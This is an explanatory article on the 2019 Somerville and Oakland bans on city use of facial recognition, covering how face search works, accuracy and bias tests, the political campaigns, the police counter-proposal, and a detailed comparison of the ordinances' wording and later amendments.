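# The Somerville and Oakland bans on government facial recognition, 2019

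## Police face recognition and the rules before June 2019

On June 27, 2019, the city council of Somerville, Massachusetts, a small city next to Boston, voted unanimously to ban city departments, including the police, from using face recognition, software that compares images of faces to identify a person or confirm who they are. ACLU of Massachusetts (2019), the state branch of the American Civil Liberties Union, called Somerville the first community on the East Coast to do so. The city council of Oakland, California, unanimously approved a similar law in a first vote on July 16, which public radio station KHSU covered in *Oakland City Council Votes to Ban Facial Recognition Software*. The council gave final approval on September 17, according to the Tenth Amendment Center (2019), an advocacy group. San Francisco had passed a similar law before either city, in May. All three laws are bans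 with no end date, and only a new vote can lift them.

### How a face search works

*Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), by a scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal laboratory that tests face recognition products, describes how the software works. The software finds the face in a photograph and aligns it, and a neural network converts the face into a list of numbers called a template. Two photographs of the same person should produce similar templates, and photographs of different people should produce dissimilar ones. The software compares two templates, calculates a similarity score, and counts them as a match if the score is above a threshold that the system's owner chooses. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones.

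Police usually use face recognition to put a name to a stranger in a picture, so they compare the picture with every face in a database. A phone that unlocks for its owner makes a single comparison, between the face in front of it and the face on file, which engineers call verification.

Police can run such a search with or without a score threshold. In an example of Grother's, a search finds eight faces with scores from 3.142 down to 0.016. With a threshold of 3.0, the system returns only one. If the police set no threshold and ask for the top eight, it returns all eight, however poor the resemblance, and an officer looks through them. Without a threshold, the software always returns candidates, even when the person in the picture isn't in the database. In that case every candidate is wrong, so Grother puts the algorithm's false alarm rate at 100 percent. The officer then has to catch the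 error, and people are bad at comparing photographs of faces they don't know.

Real-time face recognition matches faces in live video as people pass a camera. In an after-the-fact search, an investigator compares a still image, perhaps from a shop's security camera, with a database of known faces. Oakland's police wanted the city to ban only real-time use, according to Techwire's *Oakland approves facial recognition technology ban*.

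The size of the database changes what an error rate means. On NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a page of results from its Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, the agency compares products at a threshold where photographs of two different people wrongly match 3 times in 100,000. For verification that is a small risk, since a stranger would pass as the owner about once in 33,000 tries. Now suppose that a detective uses the same threshold to search a million driver's license photos for a man who is not among them:

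1,000,000 comparisons × 0.00003 = 30 false matches

The detective gets about thirty names, all of them wrong. If the man is in the database, he is one name among roughly thirty-one.

Real-time use produces more false matches because every passer-by is a new search. With a false match rate of 0.00003 per comparison and a watch list of 10,000 faces, the chance that an innocent person matches at least one face is 1 − (1 − 0.00003)^10,000, or about 26 percent. No police force would tolerate that rate, so it would raise the match threshold. But even at one false match per million comparisons, the system would flag about ten of every thousand innocent people who walked past. These figures assume that a search is a series of separate comparisons. NIST cautions that some search algorithms work differently, and testers have to measure their false match rates directly.

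### What councils knew about accuracy, and what NIST finds now

Two tests from 2018 came up repeatedly in 2019. When the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) welcomed the Somerville vote, it cited MIT Media Lab researchers on high error rates for women and people of color. The lab's best-known work on the subject was *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and labeled them by sex and skin tone. They then used the photographs to test commercial products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classified faces as male or female. The highest error rate for any product was 0.8 percent on lighter-skinned men and 34.7 percent on darker-skinned women.

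Buolamwini and Gebru measured how accurately software classified gender. They did not test whether it could identify people by searching a database, and a product that misjudges someone's sex may still recognize them. Their results gave councils good reason to suspect that face recognition would also fail more often for some groups than for others, but they did not measure how often a police search would name the wrong person.

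The ACLU's test more closely resembled police work. Its Northern California branch used Rekognition, which Amazon sold to police, to compare the 535 members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photos. The software matched 28 members to photos of other people. People of color made up about a fifth of Congress but nearly two-fifths of the false matches. VentureBeat's *San Francisco first in nation to ban facial recognition software* (2019) reported that Aaron Peskin, the San Francisco supervisor who wrote that city's ban, cited the result.

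Amazon objected that the ACLU had left the confidence threshold at the default of 80 percent, when Amazon recommended 99 percent for police. That is a fair criticism of the figure of 28, although a police department could just as easily leave the default in place. Amazon also argued, in a statement that KHSU carried, that police should use Rekognition only to narrow the field for a human reviewer. The test also shows the effect of database size. The software made more than 13 million comparisons. If each of the 28 members matched one arrest photo, the software was wrong about twice per million comparisons, but it still wrongly matched about one member in nineteen.

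Both tests are now out of date because the software has improved a great deal. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15 percent of the people who were in the database, at a threshold where one search in a thousand for an absent person produced a false match. In June 2026 Grother put the success rate of a face search at 100 percent, provided that the algorithm is a recent leading one, the person is in the database, the photograph on file is not too old, and the image is of reasonable quality and has not been manipulated. Images from crime scenes are often not good enough. The age of the photograph also matters. A 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI, which sells face search to police, missed 15.5 percent of women whose photograph on file was taken ten years earlier, in their early teens.

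Face recognition has become more accurate overall, but error rates still differ between groups. For one algorithm, using the same threshold for everyone, Grother shows a false match rate of about 1 in 24,000 between young men from Eastern Europe and about 1 in 1,550 between young men from West Africa. The gap can be wider in a database search. One of his charts shows false matches in roughly one in 1,300 searches for Eastern European men and one in 16 for East Asian women. NIST traces missed matches and false matches to different causes. Missed matches depend heavily on photography, such as poor lighting of dark skin. False matches between similar-looking people occur even in pristine portraits, so better cameras would not prevent them. One possible cause is that the developer trained the algorithm on too few faces from a group.

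Somerville and Oakland voted in the summer of 2019, before NIST published its large study that December of how face recognition accuracy differs by sex, age and race. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States that followed a face recognition error, as of March 2026.

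### Oversight before prohibition

Several local governments had already adopted milder laws, called surveillance oversight ordinances. These require a city department to explain a surveillance technology in public and get the council's approval before acquiring or using it. Santa Clara County, California, passed one in June 2016, and Seattle strengthened its own the next year, according to ACLU of Massachusetts (2017). The national ACLU promoted such laws as "Community Control Over Police Surveillance", and its *Oakland Approves Face Recognition Surveillance Ban* counted the face recognition bans as part of the same effort.

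Oakland passed its version in May 2018. ACLU of Northern California's *Oakland Becomes Latest Municipality to Reclaim Local Control Over Surveillance Technologies* lists Davis and Berkeley, besides Santa Clara County, as places in the state that had acted earlier. The Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Adding Chapter 9.64 to the Oakland Municipal Code* (2018), in the version that a committee amended that April, sets out the procedure:

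1. Before seeking money or proposals for a technology, city staff notify the chair of the Privacy Advisory Commission, an appointed body of citizens.
2. Staff give the commission a report on the technology's likely effects and a draft policy for its use. The commission has 90 days to recommend that the council adopt, change or reject the policy.
3. The council decides at a public hearing. To approve, it must find that the benefits outweigh the costs, that the proposal protects civil liberties, and that no less harmful alternative would work as well.
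4. Staff report on the technology every year, and the council can withdraw its approval.

Staff could skip the council's approval in an emergency or at an event of 10,000 people or more, but had to report to the commission afterward. Residents could sue over violations, and anyone the city had unlawfully surveilled could collect at least $1,000.

The ordinance explicitly covered facial recognition software, so Oakland's police already needed the council's permission to use it a year before the ban. The ban removed the council's power to grant that permission case by case.

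Somerville's rules came from an executive policy that Mayor Joseph Curtatone signed on October 4, 2017, and that the city announced in *New Somerville Policy First in MA to Add Controls, Require Public Transparency*. ACLU of Massachusetts' *Victory! Somerville mayor issues new surveillance oversight and transparency policy* describes three steps. A department sent the mayor details of the technology it wanted, which the city posted online; the Board of Aldermen, as the council was then called, approved the money; and the mayor approved or refused the request. Video cameras were the only surveillance technology the city had at the time. Because the policy was a mayoral order, it was less permanent than an ordinance passed by the council.

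### San Francisco's ban

San Francisco combined the two approaches. "We can have good policing without being a police state," VentureBeat quoted Peskin as saying. Most of his ordinance is an oversight law, and the City of Berkeley's *Adopt an Ordinance Amending Berkeley Municipal Code Chapter 2.99* (2019) describes it as modeled on Berkeley's own. Other technologies, such as license plate readers and drones, could still be approved, but face recognition could not.

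San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's council, first passed the ordinance on May 14, 2019, by 8 to 1 with two members absent, according to Piedmont Exedra's *SF Supes vote to ban facial recognition technology* (2019). The board's *Meeting Minutes* (2019) record a final vote of 10 to 1 a week later. Catherine Stefani dissented both times. The law took effect on July 1.

The board passed a near-identical companion ordinance on June 4, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Administrative Code* (2019). Under its text no city department may "obtain, retain, access, or use" face recognition technology, or any information that comes from it. There are several ways around the clause:

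- A department that receives such information without asking for it commits no violation, provided that it logs the event in an annual report.
- The ban leaves out federally regulated facilities at the airport and port.
- The district attorney and the sheriff can exempt their investigations by certifying in writing that they need a particular technology.

The ordinance does not make clear whether the ban applies in emergencies. One section lets departments use surveillance technology in an emergency for up to seven days "without following the provisions of this Chapter", but the ban applies "notwithstanding" those same provisions. Anyone may sue to enforce the ordinance after giving the city 30 days to correct the problem. A successful plaintiff recovers legal costs but no damages.

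San Francisco's ban changed little for its police at first, because the department was not using face recognition that spring, according to Biometric Update's *Oakland considers banning public facial recognition use*. The ban is still in the San Francisco Administrative Code, with amendments. Departments may now keep a device whose built-in face recognition they cannot delete, as long as they don't use the feature. The police may also try out other surveillance technology for a year before submitting a policy to the board.

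### What a city can and cannot regulate

A city council can control what its own departments buy, which agreements they sign and what information they use. It has no such authority over federal agencies or over state agencies, which answer to the governor and legislature. In 2019 the Massachusetts State Police and the state's Registry of Motor Vehicles both scanned faces, as did some boarding gates at Boston's Logan Airport, according to Boston Magazine's *In Landmark Vote, Somerville City Council Blocks Law Enforcement from Using Facial*. Somerville's council could not stop any of them. Oakland and San Francisco could not restrain the FBI, whose face recognition program, KHSU reported, drew on more than 640 million photographs, including driver's license photos from 21 states, though not California.

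A council can control what its own police do with other agencies' results, so San Francisco's clause covers information from face recognition as well as the software itself. A San Francisco detective may not ask the FBI to run a suspect's photograph and then act on the name that comes back. If the FBI sends the name unprompted, the detective may use it, but the department must log it.

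## How the Somerville and Oakland bans were won

The Somerville and Oakland proposals both came up in the first days of May 2019, before any American city had passed a ban, and both passed unanimously. In Somerville, a city councilor wrote the law with the ACLU of Massachusetts and soon won the support of most of his colleagues. Oakland's proposal came from the city's Privacy Advisory Commission, and the police department tried to narrow it.

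### Somerville

Ben Ewen-Campen, who represented Ward 3 on the Somerville council, began with a petition (MassLive, *‘It’s untested, biased’*, 2019). It drew 248 signatures, 140 of them from Somerville (Grimes, *Facial recognition technology banned by city*, 2019), a small number for a city of about 80,000 people. Ewen-Campen drafted the ordinance with the ACLU of Massachusetts (GovTech, *Somerville, Mass., Council Votes to Ban Facial Recognition*).

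Ewen-Campen introduced the proposed ban on Thursday, May 9, before San Francisco's supervisors first voted on theirs on May 14. The May 9 date comes from a Boston Globe article that the privacy blogger Dissent (2019) excerpted the following Monday in *Somerville moves to ban facial recognition surveillance*. It is consistent with a press release that the ACLU of Massachusetts issued the morning after the introduction, which describes San Francisco as still considering a ban.

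In the same release he argued that few residents would support a law requiring them to wear an identification badge whenever they left the house, and that face recognition amounted to the same thing. Boston 25 News' *Somerville looking to ban police, city use of facial recognition technology* reported majority support on the council within days. Nine of the eleven councilors eventually sponsored the ordinance, according to the Tenth Amendment Center.

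With passage likely, the council's Legislative Matters Committee concentrated on enforcement. GovTech reported that its members spent several hours on it and agreed on an amendment that kept information from unlawful face recognition out of city proceedings and let residents sue for damages. The final draft also preserved any rights people had under state or federal law, in case those laws changed. The committee approved the ordinance on June 25. Fight for the Future, a national digital rights group, called that vote "the big one" in *City of Somerville Takes Major Step to Follow San Francisco* (2019).

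Two days later Ewen-Campen invited Emiliano Falcon of the ACLU to address the full council. Falcon argued that the technology was unregulated, inherently dangerous, and a threat to civil rights. The council then passed the ordinance 11 to 0. Ewen-Campen said the ban should last "until our society can come up with transparent democratic regulations", Grimes reported, but the ordinance has no end date. Mayor Joseph Curtatone signed it the next afternoon, June 28, Boston Magazine reported. He cited false identifications and bias against minorities in a diverse city, according to Common Dreams' *Privacy Advocates Celebrate as Massachusetts City Becomes Second in US*.

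Police representatives elsewhere in the state were more cautious. Scott Hovsepian, president of the Massachusetts Coalition of Police, a union, told the Globe that the technology could be "an incredibly useful tool" and that he didn't want lawmakers to dismiss it outright. Boston's police commissioner, William Gross, said the software would have to be "100% effective" before he would support it, according to WBUR's *Somerville Bans Government Use Of Facial Recognition Tech*.

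Somerville banned face recognition some months before its council passed a surveillance oversight ordinance, according to Privacy SOS's *Victory! Somerville passes surveillance oversight ordinance*. In June 2019 the city had only the mayor's 2017 policy. Oakland already had an oversight ordinance, so its police could argue that a ban was unnecessary.

### What "Press Pause on Face Surveillance" contributed

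The ACLU of Massachusetts launched its campaign "Press Pause on Face Surveillance" on June 18, nine days before the Somerville vote. Ewen-Campen's ordinance had by then been before the council for 40 days, with majority support for most of that time, so the campaign was not why the council took up the ban or why most members backed it. The ACLU's earlier help with drafting the ordinance mattered more than the campaign.

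The launch may still have helped in the final week. It brought press coverage and a poll that EFF quoted when it asked Somerville residents to speak at the committee's meeting. After the committee vote, according to the ACLU of Massachusetts, Kade Crockford, the director of its Technology for Liberty program, began a statement with "Massachusetts voters agree".

The polling firm Beacon Research telephoned 503 registered Massachusetts voters between May 22 and May 29, with a margin of error of 4 percentage points. GBH, a Boston public broadcaster, reported the questions in paraphrase:

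- 91 percent thought it important to regulate government use of face recognition.
- 76 percent disagreed that the government should be able to monitor and track people with the technology.
- 79 percent supported a moratorium on government use, 59 percent strongly and 20 percent somewhat. Nineteen percent opposed it.

The ACLU of Massachusetts described the first result somewhat more strongly, saying that 91 percent thought the state "needs to regulate" the technology. It also reported that 84 percent of Democrats, 82 percent of independents and 50 percent of Republicans favored the moratorium. The Republican figure is the least certain. If a tenth of the sample was Republican, the figure comes from about fifty people and has a margin of error of roughly 14 points.

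The poll is good evidence that voters wanted rules, but weaker evidence that they wanted Somerville's ban, because Beacon surveyed the whole state and asked about a moratorium. A voter could favor a pause while legislators wrote rules and still oppose a ban with no end date.

The campaign asked for a moratorium because its target was the state legislature. Senator Cynthia Creem's bill, S.1385, and Representative David Rogers's, H.1538, would have stopped government use of facial recognition until legislators passed a law on who could use it and for what purposes. That law would also have had to include accuracy audits, privacy protections and a means of enforcement. Crockford told reporters that the subject was "relatively complex" to regulate, and that a moratorium would give legislators time and a reason to hurry.

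A city could not ban the main face recognition systems in Massachusetts, because they belonged to the state. The Registry of Motor Vehicles had used the software since 2006 and ran searches for police, Crockford said, and the State Police let other agencies search its mugshots. The Globe had reported in 2015 that law enforcement agencies had sent the registry 258 photographs to search, and that 72 of the scans came from federal agencies. The ACLU therefore supported a statewide moratorium as well as the city ban, and Somerville's council endorsed the two state bills, according to EFF. But Governor Charlie Baker said that month that the issue was largely one for the federal government.

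### Oakland

Brian Hofer chaired Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission and ran a nonprofit called Secure Justice. He had also helped write San Francisco's ban, KHSU reported. He and another commissioner, Heather Patterson, put a draft ban for Oakland on the commission's agenda for May 2. The draft takes up less than a page in the commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2019). It added a definition of face recognition to the city's 2018 surveillance oversight ordinance, along with a subsection forbidding city staff to use the technology or information obtained from it.

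Four members of the public spoke, all in favor, according to the commission's minutes. They included Matt Cagle, an attorney at the ACLU of Northern California, and Sameena Usman of the Council on American-Islamic Relations, a Muslim civil rights group. All six commissioners present approved the draft. Police staff presented two other items that evening, but the minutes record no police objection to the ban. Hofer acknowledged that the move was mostly symbolic, since no city agency he knew of used the software, according to KTVU's *Oakland Privacy Commission recommends against using facial recognition technology*.

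The commission can only advise, so the draft needed a sponsor on the city council, and Council President Rebecca Kaplan took it up. The City of Oakland's *Face Recognition Technology* (2019), an agenda item for May 23, records her request to put it on the Public Safety Committee's June 11 agenda. The committee heard it on June 25 instead. By then the police had filed their own report, which the City of Oakland's *Public Safety Committee* (2019) agenda lists beside Kaplan's.

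Kaplan argued in her memo that facial recognition was often inaccurate, lacked established ethical standards, was invasive, and was easy for governments to abuse, as summarized in *Oakland Becomes Third U.S. City to Ban Facial Recognition* (Haskins, 2019). She warned that mistaken identifications could lead to the misuse of force, false imprisonment and the persecution of minorities.

The committee approved the ban 4 to 0 on the same day that Somerville's committee approved that city's ban. Hofer later thanked fifteen organizations that had spoken at the committee. The police were still asking for an exception for after-the-fact searches. On July 15, Fight for the Future called on residents to attend the next day's council meeting. In *It's Time For Oakland To Join the List of Cities* (2019), the group urged the council to pass the ban without "any watered down amendments".

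Cagle testified before the council, and so did Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a citizens' group that had campaigned for the 2018 ordinance. On July 16, the council voted unanimously for a ban that covered both real-time use and after-the-fact searches, according to GovTech's *Oakland Joins San Francisco in Banning Facial Recognition* (2019). Nobody dissented in the second vote on September 17, which the ACLU had described in advance as procedural.

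Councilmember Noel Gallo, who had sounded like a possible opponent in May, did not vote against the ban. He had said he would support face recognition because Oakland had too few officers to protect its residents, though he declined to comment on the proposal itself. "If you do the crime, you should also be clearly identified," he said, according to GovTech's *Like SF, Oakland Mulls Facial Recognition Software Ban*.

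### The case for a ban

Supporters in both cities first argued that facial recognition was error-prone and biased. If software misidentifies women and people of color more often, police who rely on it will stop or arrest more innocent people from those groups. Rosenberg told Haskins that the danger was greater in a department with a history of racial profiling. A resident made a similar point in a written comment to the committee, posted by the City of Oakland, noting that the city's police had been under federal oversight for 16 years.

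This argument is weak on its own because it depends on the software being inaccurate. Gross demanded 100 percent effectiveness, so a good enough product would remove his objection. Leading products have improved greatly since 2019, so the argument now has less force, although error rates still differ between groups.

A related argument would apply even if the software were perfectly accurate. EFF pointed out that police often search mugshot databases, which reflect past policing of Black and Latino neighborhoods. The software can find only people in the database. If police have arrested more people in one neighborhood than in another for the same conduct, searches will keep identifying suspects from the first and missing those from the second.

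Supporters also objected to tracking people in public. Crockford said that people going to a protest, a doctor's office or a place of worship can leave their cellphone at home but not their face. Cagle told Oakland's council much the same. More accurate software makes this problem worse because it can track people more reliably. Hofer said that even perfectly accurate face recognition would be "too radical of an expansion of government power over our lives", and the San Francisco supervisor Aaron Peskin made the same argument in Newsweek.

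People who expect the police to identify them may also avoid lawful meetings and religious services. Usman based this argument on past surveillance. An ACLU lawsuit had forced the FBI to release more than 50,000 pages, which showed that its San Francisco agents took notes on Muslims' religious activities between 2004 and 2010. The files are evidence that the government has monitored lawful worship, but they don't show how many people would stay away from a mosque because of face recognition, and supporters offered no measurement of that. The argument applies even if the software makes no mistakes, because people have more reason to worry about a system that reliably recognizes them.

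Finally, supporters wanted to act before police came to depend on the technology. "We wanted to stop it before it gets out in the wild," Hofer said. Oakland had no contract to cancel and no detectives who would lose a familiar tool, so a ban was politically easy. This argument applies equally to accurate software, but it gives no reason to ban a technology that is otherwise acceptable. An early ban also keeps a city from learning how many of its own cases the software might have solved.

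### The police counter-proposal

Oakland's police chief, Anne Kirkpatrick, told the Public Safety Committee that her department had no face recognition software and no plans to acquire it, but she advised against a total ban. She proposed that the council prohibit real-time use and let officers use the technology to search mugshots after the fact. The San Mateo County Sheriff's Office already ran a system for such searches, and other agencies could use it through the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, which shares information among police forces, according to ABC7 News' *Oakland bans city use of facial recognition tech* (2019). Oakland's police would have to seek approval under the 2018 ordinance to acquire their own software, and Kirkpatrick considered that an adequate safeguard.

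She wrote that after-the-fact searches could not link people to one another as they went about their daily lives, and would only speed up the slow work of comparing crime scene images with mugshots by hand. For the searches she had in mind, this is a good answer to the argument about tracking, because comparing one picture of a robber with photographs of people already arrested does not track anyone's movements around a city.

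But police can also track people after the fact. The ACLU of Massachusetts noted that vendors advertised software that could "reconstruct past movements from video footage". An officer could use it on last week's recordings to learn where someone had been, or who had attended a demonstration. A ban on only real-time use would not have prohibited this, though the police would have needed the council's approval to buy the software. A narrower exception, limited to mugshot searches in serious cases, would have prevented much of this tracking.

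Kirkpatrick's distinction did less to address error and bias, because an after-the-fact search can also produce the wrong name. Rosenberg also objected to using San Mateo's system, calling this "an outsourcing of a problematic technology". She thought Oakland would help fund the technology's development and make police use of it seem normal. One more department's searches might have had little effect on either, but which agency owned the software would make no difference to an Oakland resident it wrongly identified.

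The dispute over the existing approval process was harder to settle. In a post that Common Dreams (2019) reproduced, Cagle welcomed Oakland's vote as a decision by the public's elected representatives, "not by police or vendors acting alone and in secret". But the 2018 ordinance already met that standard, and the council could use it to refuse every request. Supporters of a ban therefore needed a reason not to consider requests one at a time. Hofer argued that the dangers were so great that the city should not "even go down this road".

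The 2018 ordinance gave them another reason. It required police to get approval for a written agreement to share surveillance technology or its results. But under a separate clause, in the copy attached to the commission's May 2 agenda, nothing in the approval rules stopped police from receiving information derived from surveillance technology for a criminal investigation. An officer who obtained a name from San Mateo could have argued that this clause made approval unnecessary. Hofer and Patterson's draft applied "notwithstanding" the approval rules, which ruled out that argument.

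Oversight also depends on what the police disclose. Just before voting for the ban on May 2, the commissioners considered a police report on the department's work with an FBI terrorism task force. Hofer said it answered only 17 of the 31 questions on the agreed template, and the commission unanimously recommended that the council reject the report.

If the software were perfectly accurate and the council approved each use in public, the main objections to mugshot searches would be unequal arrest records and the fear that police would later extend a limited use. These objections support a total ban less strongly than the objections to real-time tracking do, and a city that gave more weight to solving crimes could reasonably have accepted Kirkpatrick's compromise.

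## What the two ordinances forbid and how they are enforced

Both ordinances forbid the city to have face recognition software, use it, or use information that comes from it. They differ mainly in their exceptions and remedies. Somerville passed a short, separate law with no exceptions. Oakland added its ban to its 2018 surveillance oversight ordinance, so the remedies in that ordinance also apply to the ban. It rewrote the ban in January 2021.

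### The wording

Somerville City Council's *Banning the usage of facial technology surveillance in Somerville*, which EFF posted online, is probably a late draft, so the enacted law may differ in places. It contains the suppression clause and the damages that the Legislative Matters Committee added. However, GovTech reported that the final version had a provision preserving people's rights under state and federal law, and this text does not. It also repeats a recital and refers to violations "of this Somerville". Just after the vote, the legal website JD Supra noted that the city had published only an earlier draft.

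Oakland's 2019 wording has to be pieced together from three sources. The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *May 2 Meeting Packet* (2019) contains the original draft, and the Tenth Amendment Center quoted the definition of face recognition after the final vote in September. The Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64*, the 2021 law, prints deleted words next to their replacements. It also renumbers the list items that follow an insertion, which shows which items are new.

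| | Somerville, 2019 | Oakland, 2019 | Oakland since January 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Software that helps identify a person, or captures information about a person, from the face | Software that helps identify a person, or verify who they are, from the face | Also software that infers emotion or associations, recognition by voice, gait and other traits, and predictive policing |
| Who must obey | City departments and anyone acting for the city, including contractors and vendors | City departments and staff | City departments and staff |
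| Forbidden acts | Obtain, retain, access, use | Obtain, retain, request, access, use | Obtain, retain, request, access, use |
| Information from the technology | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Matches the city did not ask for | No exception | Excused if staff log them | Excused if staff destroy and report them |
| City phones that unlock by face | No exception | Unclear | Allowed |
| Emergencies | No exception | Probably no exception | Probably no exception |
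| Minimum damages | $1,000, or $100 per violation if that is more | $1,000, or $100 per day if that is more | $1,000, or $100 per day if that is more |
| Suppression clause | Yes | No | No |

Both definitions cover any automated or semi-automated process that "assists in" identifying someone. Both bans therefore apply even when an officer chooses among the candidates that the software returns. Neither 2019 definition distinguishes real-time use from after-the-fact searches, so each law bans both. Oakland's 2021 text makes this explicit by covering software that works "in real time or on a recording or photograph".

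Somerville's definition may be broader than Oakland's original 2019 definition, which covered only identification and verification. Somerville's includes "capturing information about an individual" from the face, which could cover software that estimates a shopper's age or mood without naming anyone.

Somerville's law also applies to more people than Oakland's. A security company that runs cameras for the city would itself break the law if it used face recognition on the job. Oakland's ban does not mention contractors, although the city would still break the law if it used a contractor's matches.

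Oakland's 2018 ordinance defines "City staff" as only those personnel whom the city administrator has authorized to seek the council's approval for surveillance technology. Read strictly, this leaves out an ordinary detective. The May 2019 draft of the ban applied only to "any City staff", but the text in force by 2021 applies to "the City or any City staff". The city includes every department, so the ban covers the police department despite the narrow definition of staff.

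### Matches from other agencies

Oakland's ban forbids staff to "request" information from face recognition, so an Oakland detective breaks the law as soon as he emails the San Mateo County Sheriff's Office to ask it to run a photograph. Oakland's police chief had wanted to keep that office's mugshot search available. A Somerville detective who sends the same email to the State Police does not clearly break the law until he reads the reply, because he has then obtained and accessed information from a face surveillance system. The difference matters if the other agency refuses, or if a resident can get the request but not the reply.

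Somerville's ordinance is harder to apply to a match that nobody asked for. If the FBI sends a Somerville detective a name from a face search, the detective has arguably obtained the information by receiving it and accessed it by opening the message. The ordinance has no exception for accidental violations, and it doesn't require that the detective knew where the name came from. A judge might decide that merely receiving something isn't "obtaining" it, but the detective would still break the law by keeping the name or acting on it.

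Oakland excuses staff who receive facial recognition information if the receipt is "inadvertent or unintentional". Under the 2019 ordinance, staff must not have asked for the information and had to record the event in an annual report, but nothing expressly stopped an officer from following up a name received this way. The 2021 amendment requires staff to destroy every copy of the information as soon as they discover what it is, and forbids them to use it for any purpose. The only exception is that they may keep or use evidence that helps to clear a suspect if the law requires it. Staff must also send a written report to the next regular meeting of the Privacy Advisory Commission, explaining what the city has done to prevent a repeat. The report then goes to the council.

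Police often circulate a photograph and ask whether anyone recognizes the person. Another agency might run the photograph through face recognition and reply with a name. Oakland's ordinance doesn't make clear whether a detective who asked only for a name has solicited face recognition results. Either way, he has to destroy the name once he learns how the agency found it. If the agency never tells him, he has nothing to report, and neither city's law is likely to stop him from using the name.

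The ACLU of Northern California's *Model Legislation for a Ban on Facial Recognition*, written after several cities had passed bans, combines the two approaches. It excuses unsolicited information if the department logs it and sends the log to the council within seven days. It also includes a suppression clause almost identical to Somerville's.

### Phones that unlock by face

Oakland's definition of facial recognition explicitly includes verification, which is what a phone does when it unlocks by face. The city's 2018 ordinance excluded ordinary phones from surveillance technology, but the ban overrides the rest of that ordinance, so in 2019 it was doubtful whether the exclusion exempted phones with face unlock from the ban.

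At some point between May 2019 and January 2021, the Oakland council amended its ordinance to let city employees unlock their work phones by face. The 2021 text excludes a phone from the definition of surveillance technology only if staff use its built-in face recognition solely to log in for city business. Another new sentence limits the ban on biometric technology to surveillance technology, so the ban does not cover these phones.

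San Francisco's rule is stricter than Oakland's. *Acquisition, Retention, and Use of Surveillance Technology* (2019), which the San Francisco Board of Supervisors passed 11 to 0 on December 17, 2019, lets a department keep a phone with built-in face recognition but not use the feature. A San Francisco employee therefore has to type a passcode, while an Oakland employee with the same phone can unlock it by face. Before buying such a phone, the department must state in writing that face recognition is not the reason for the purchase. The purchaser must also find that the city needs the phone's other functions for essential work and cannot get the product without face recognition. The department must then certify its compliance on its website each year.

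The amendment may also have weakened San Francisco's ban in another way. The ban now covers face recognition, and information from it, "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device". Read literally, this excludes a search that the FBI runs on its own computers, even at a San Francisco detective's request. That reading is probably wrong, because the law still excuses the department for receiving results only if it did not ask for them. This condition would have little purpose if the ban did not cover other agencies' searches at all.

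Somerville's ordinance has no exception for phones that unlock by recognizing their owner's face. The city could argue that such a phone isn't "identifying an individual", but a strict reader could answer that it captures information about the owner's face, which the definition also covers. The risk to the city is probably small, since an employee who chose to set up the feature would make a poor plaintiff. Still, a council copying the ordinance would do well to add an exception.

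### Emergencies

Somerville's ordinance has no emergency exception, so police may not run a face search even if a camera has recorded the face of someone who kidnapped a child.

The emergency exception in Oakland's oversight ordinance applies when staff believe in good faith that they need a technology because someone is in danger of death or serious injury. Police reported using the exception for surveillance equipment, and the city's Privacy Advisory Commission had reports of such uses on its agenda for September 3, 2020.

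The emergency exception probably does not extend to face recognition. It lets staff act without following the approval rules in section 9.64.030, but the ban is in section 9.64.045. The ban also applies "notwithstanding any other provision of this Chapter", which includes the emergency exception. A police lawyer could argue that a rule written for emergencies should prevail over a general ban, but lawmakers use words like "notwithstanding" to settle such conflicts.

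The May 2019 draft would have let police use face recognition whenever they believed that a life was at risk. It placed the ban inside section 9.64.030 and made it override only that section, so the emergency exception would have suspended the ban along with the approval rules. Moving the ban to its own section kept the exception from suspending it.

Because the rule is absolute, Oakland's police could not ask the FBI for the name from a facial recognition search, even in the kidnapping case. They could hand the case to the FBI, which could run its own search and make its own arrest. A council that found this unacceptable could write a narrow exception for threats to life and require a report afterward, as Oakland already does for other surveillance technology.

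### Shops and federal agencies

Both laws apply only to the city, so a supermarket in Somerville or Oakland may scan its customers' faces, but the police may not use the results. If the manager gives an officer security footage of a theft and a name that the store's facial recognition software produced, the officer may use the footage but not the name. An Oakland officer who had not asked for the name would also have to destroy and report it.

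Besides regulating government use, Portland, Oregon, forbids private companies to use face recognition in places open to the public, such as shops and hotels, with some exceptions.

Federal agents may also use face recognition in both cities, but city police who work with them are still city employees. In 2018 one Oakland officer belonged to the FBI's Joint Terrorism Task Force and took part once or twice a month, according to a memo from Police Chief Anne Kirkpatrick to the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission. The FBI gave him access to its office and data systems, but Kirkpatrick wrote that the department held him to all Oakland laws. Under the ban, an officer in that position may not run a face search on an FBI computer or ask an agent to run one for him, although the agent may run the same search for a federal case.

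### What Oakland added in 2021

The commission began discussing amendments to the oversight ordinance in the summer of 2020. Members Brian Hofer, Heather Patterson and Henry Gage proposed them, and a small group worked on the details with the police. All eight council members voted for the amendments, including Noel Gallo, who had spoken in favor of face recognition in 2019.

The amended ban covers "Biometric Surveillance Technology", which means face recognition and other ways of recognizing people from a distance by their bodies or behavior. In its recitals, the council mentioned a Pentagon laser that could identify someone by heartbeat from up to 200 meters away, and Chinese police tests of software that recognizes people by their walk. The definition also includes voice recognition, and EFF believed Oakland was the first city to ban government use of that technology. Police may still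 identify people from fingerprints and palm prints that they take by hand during an investigation or detention.

The council also widened the definition of face recognition to include software that examines a face, head or body to infer someone's emotions, associations, expressions or location, even if it never produces a name. This wording does not appear in the May 2019 draft or in the definition the Tenth Amendment Center quoted that September, so the council probably added it in 2021.

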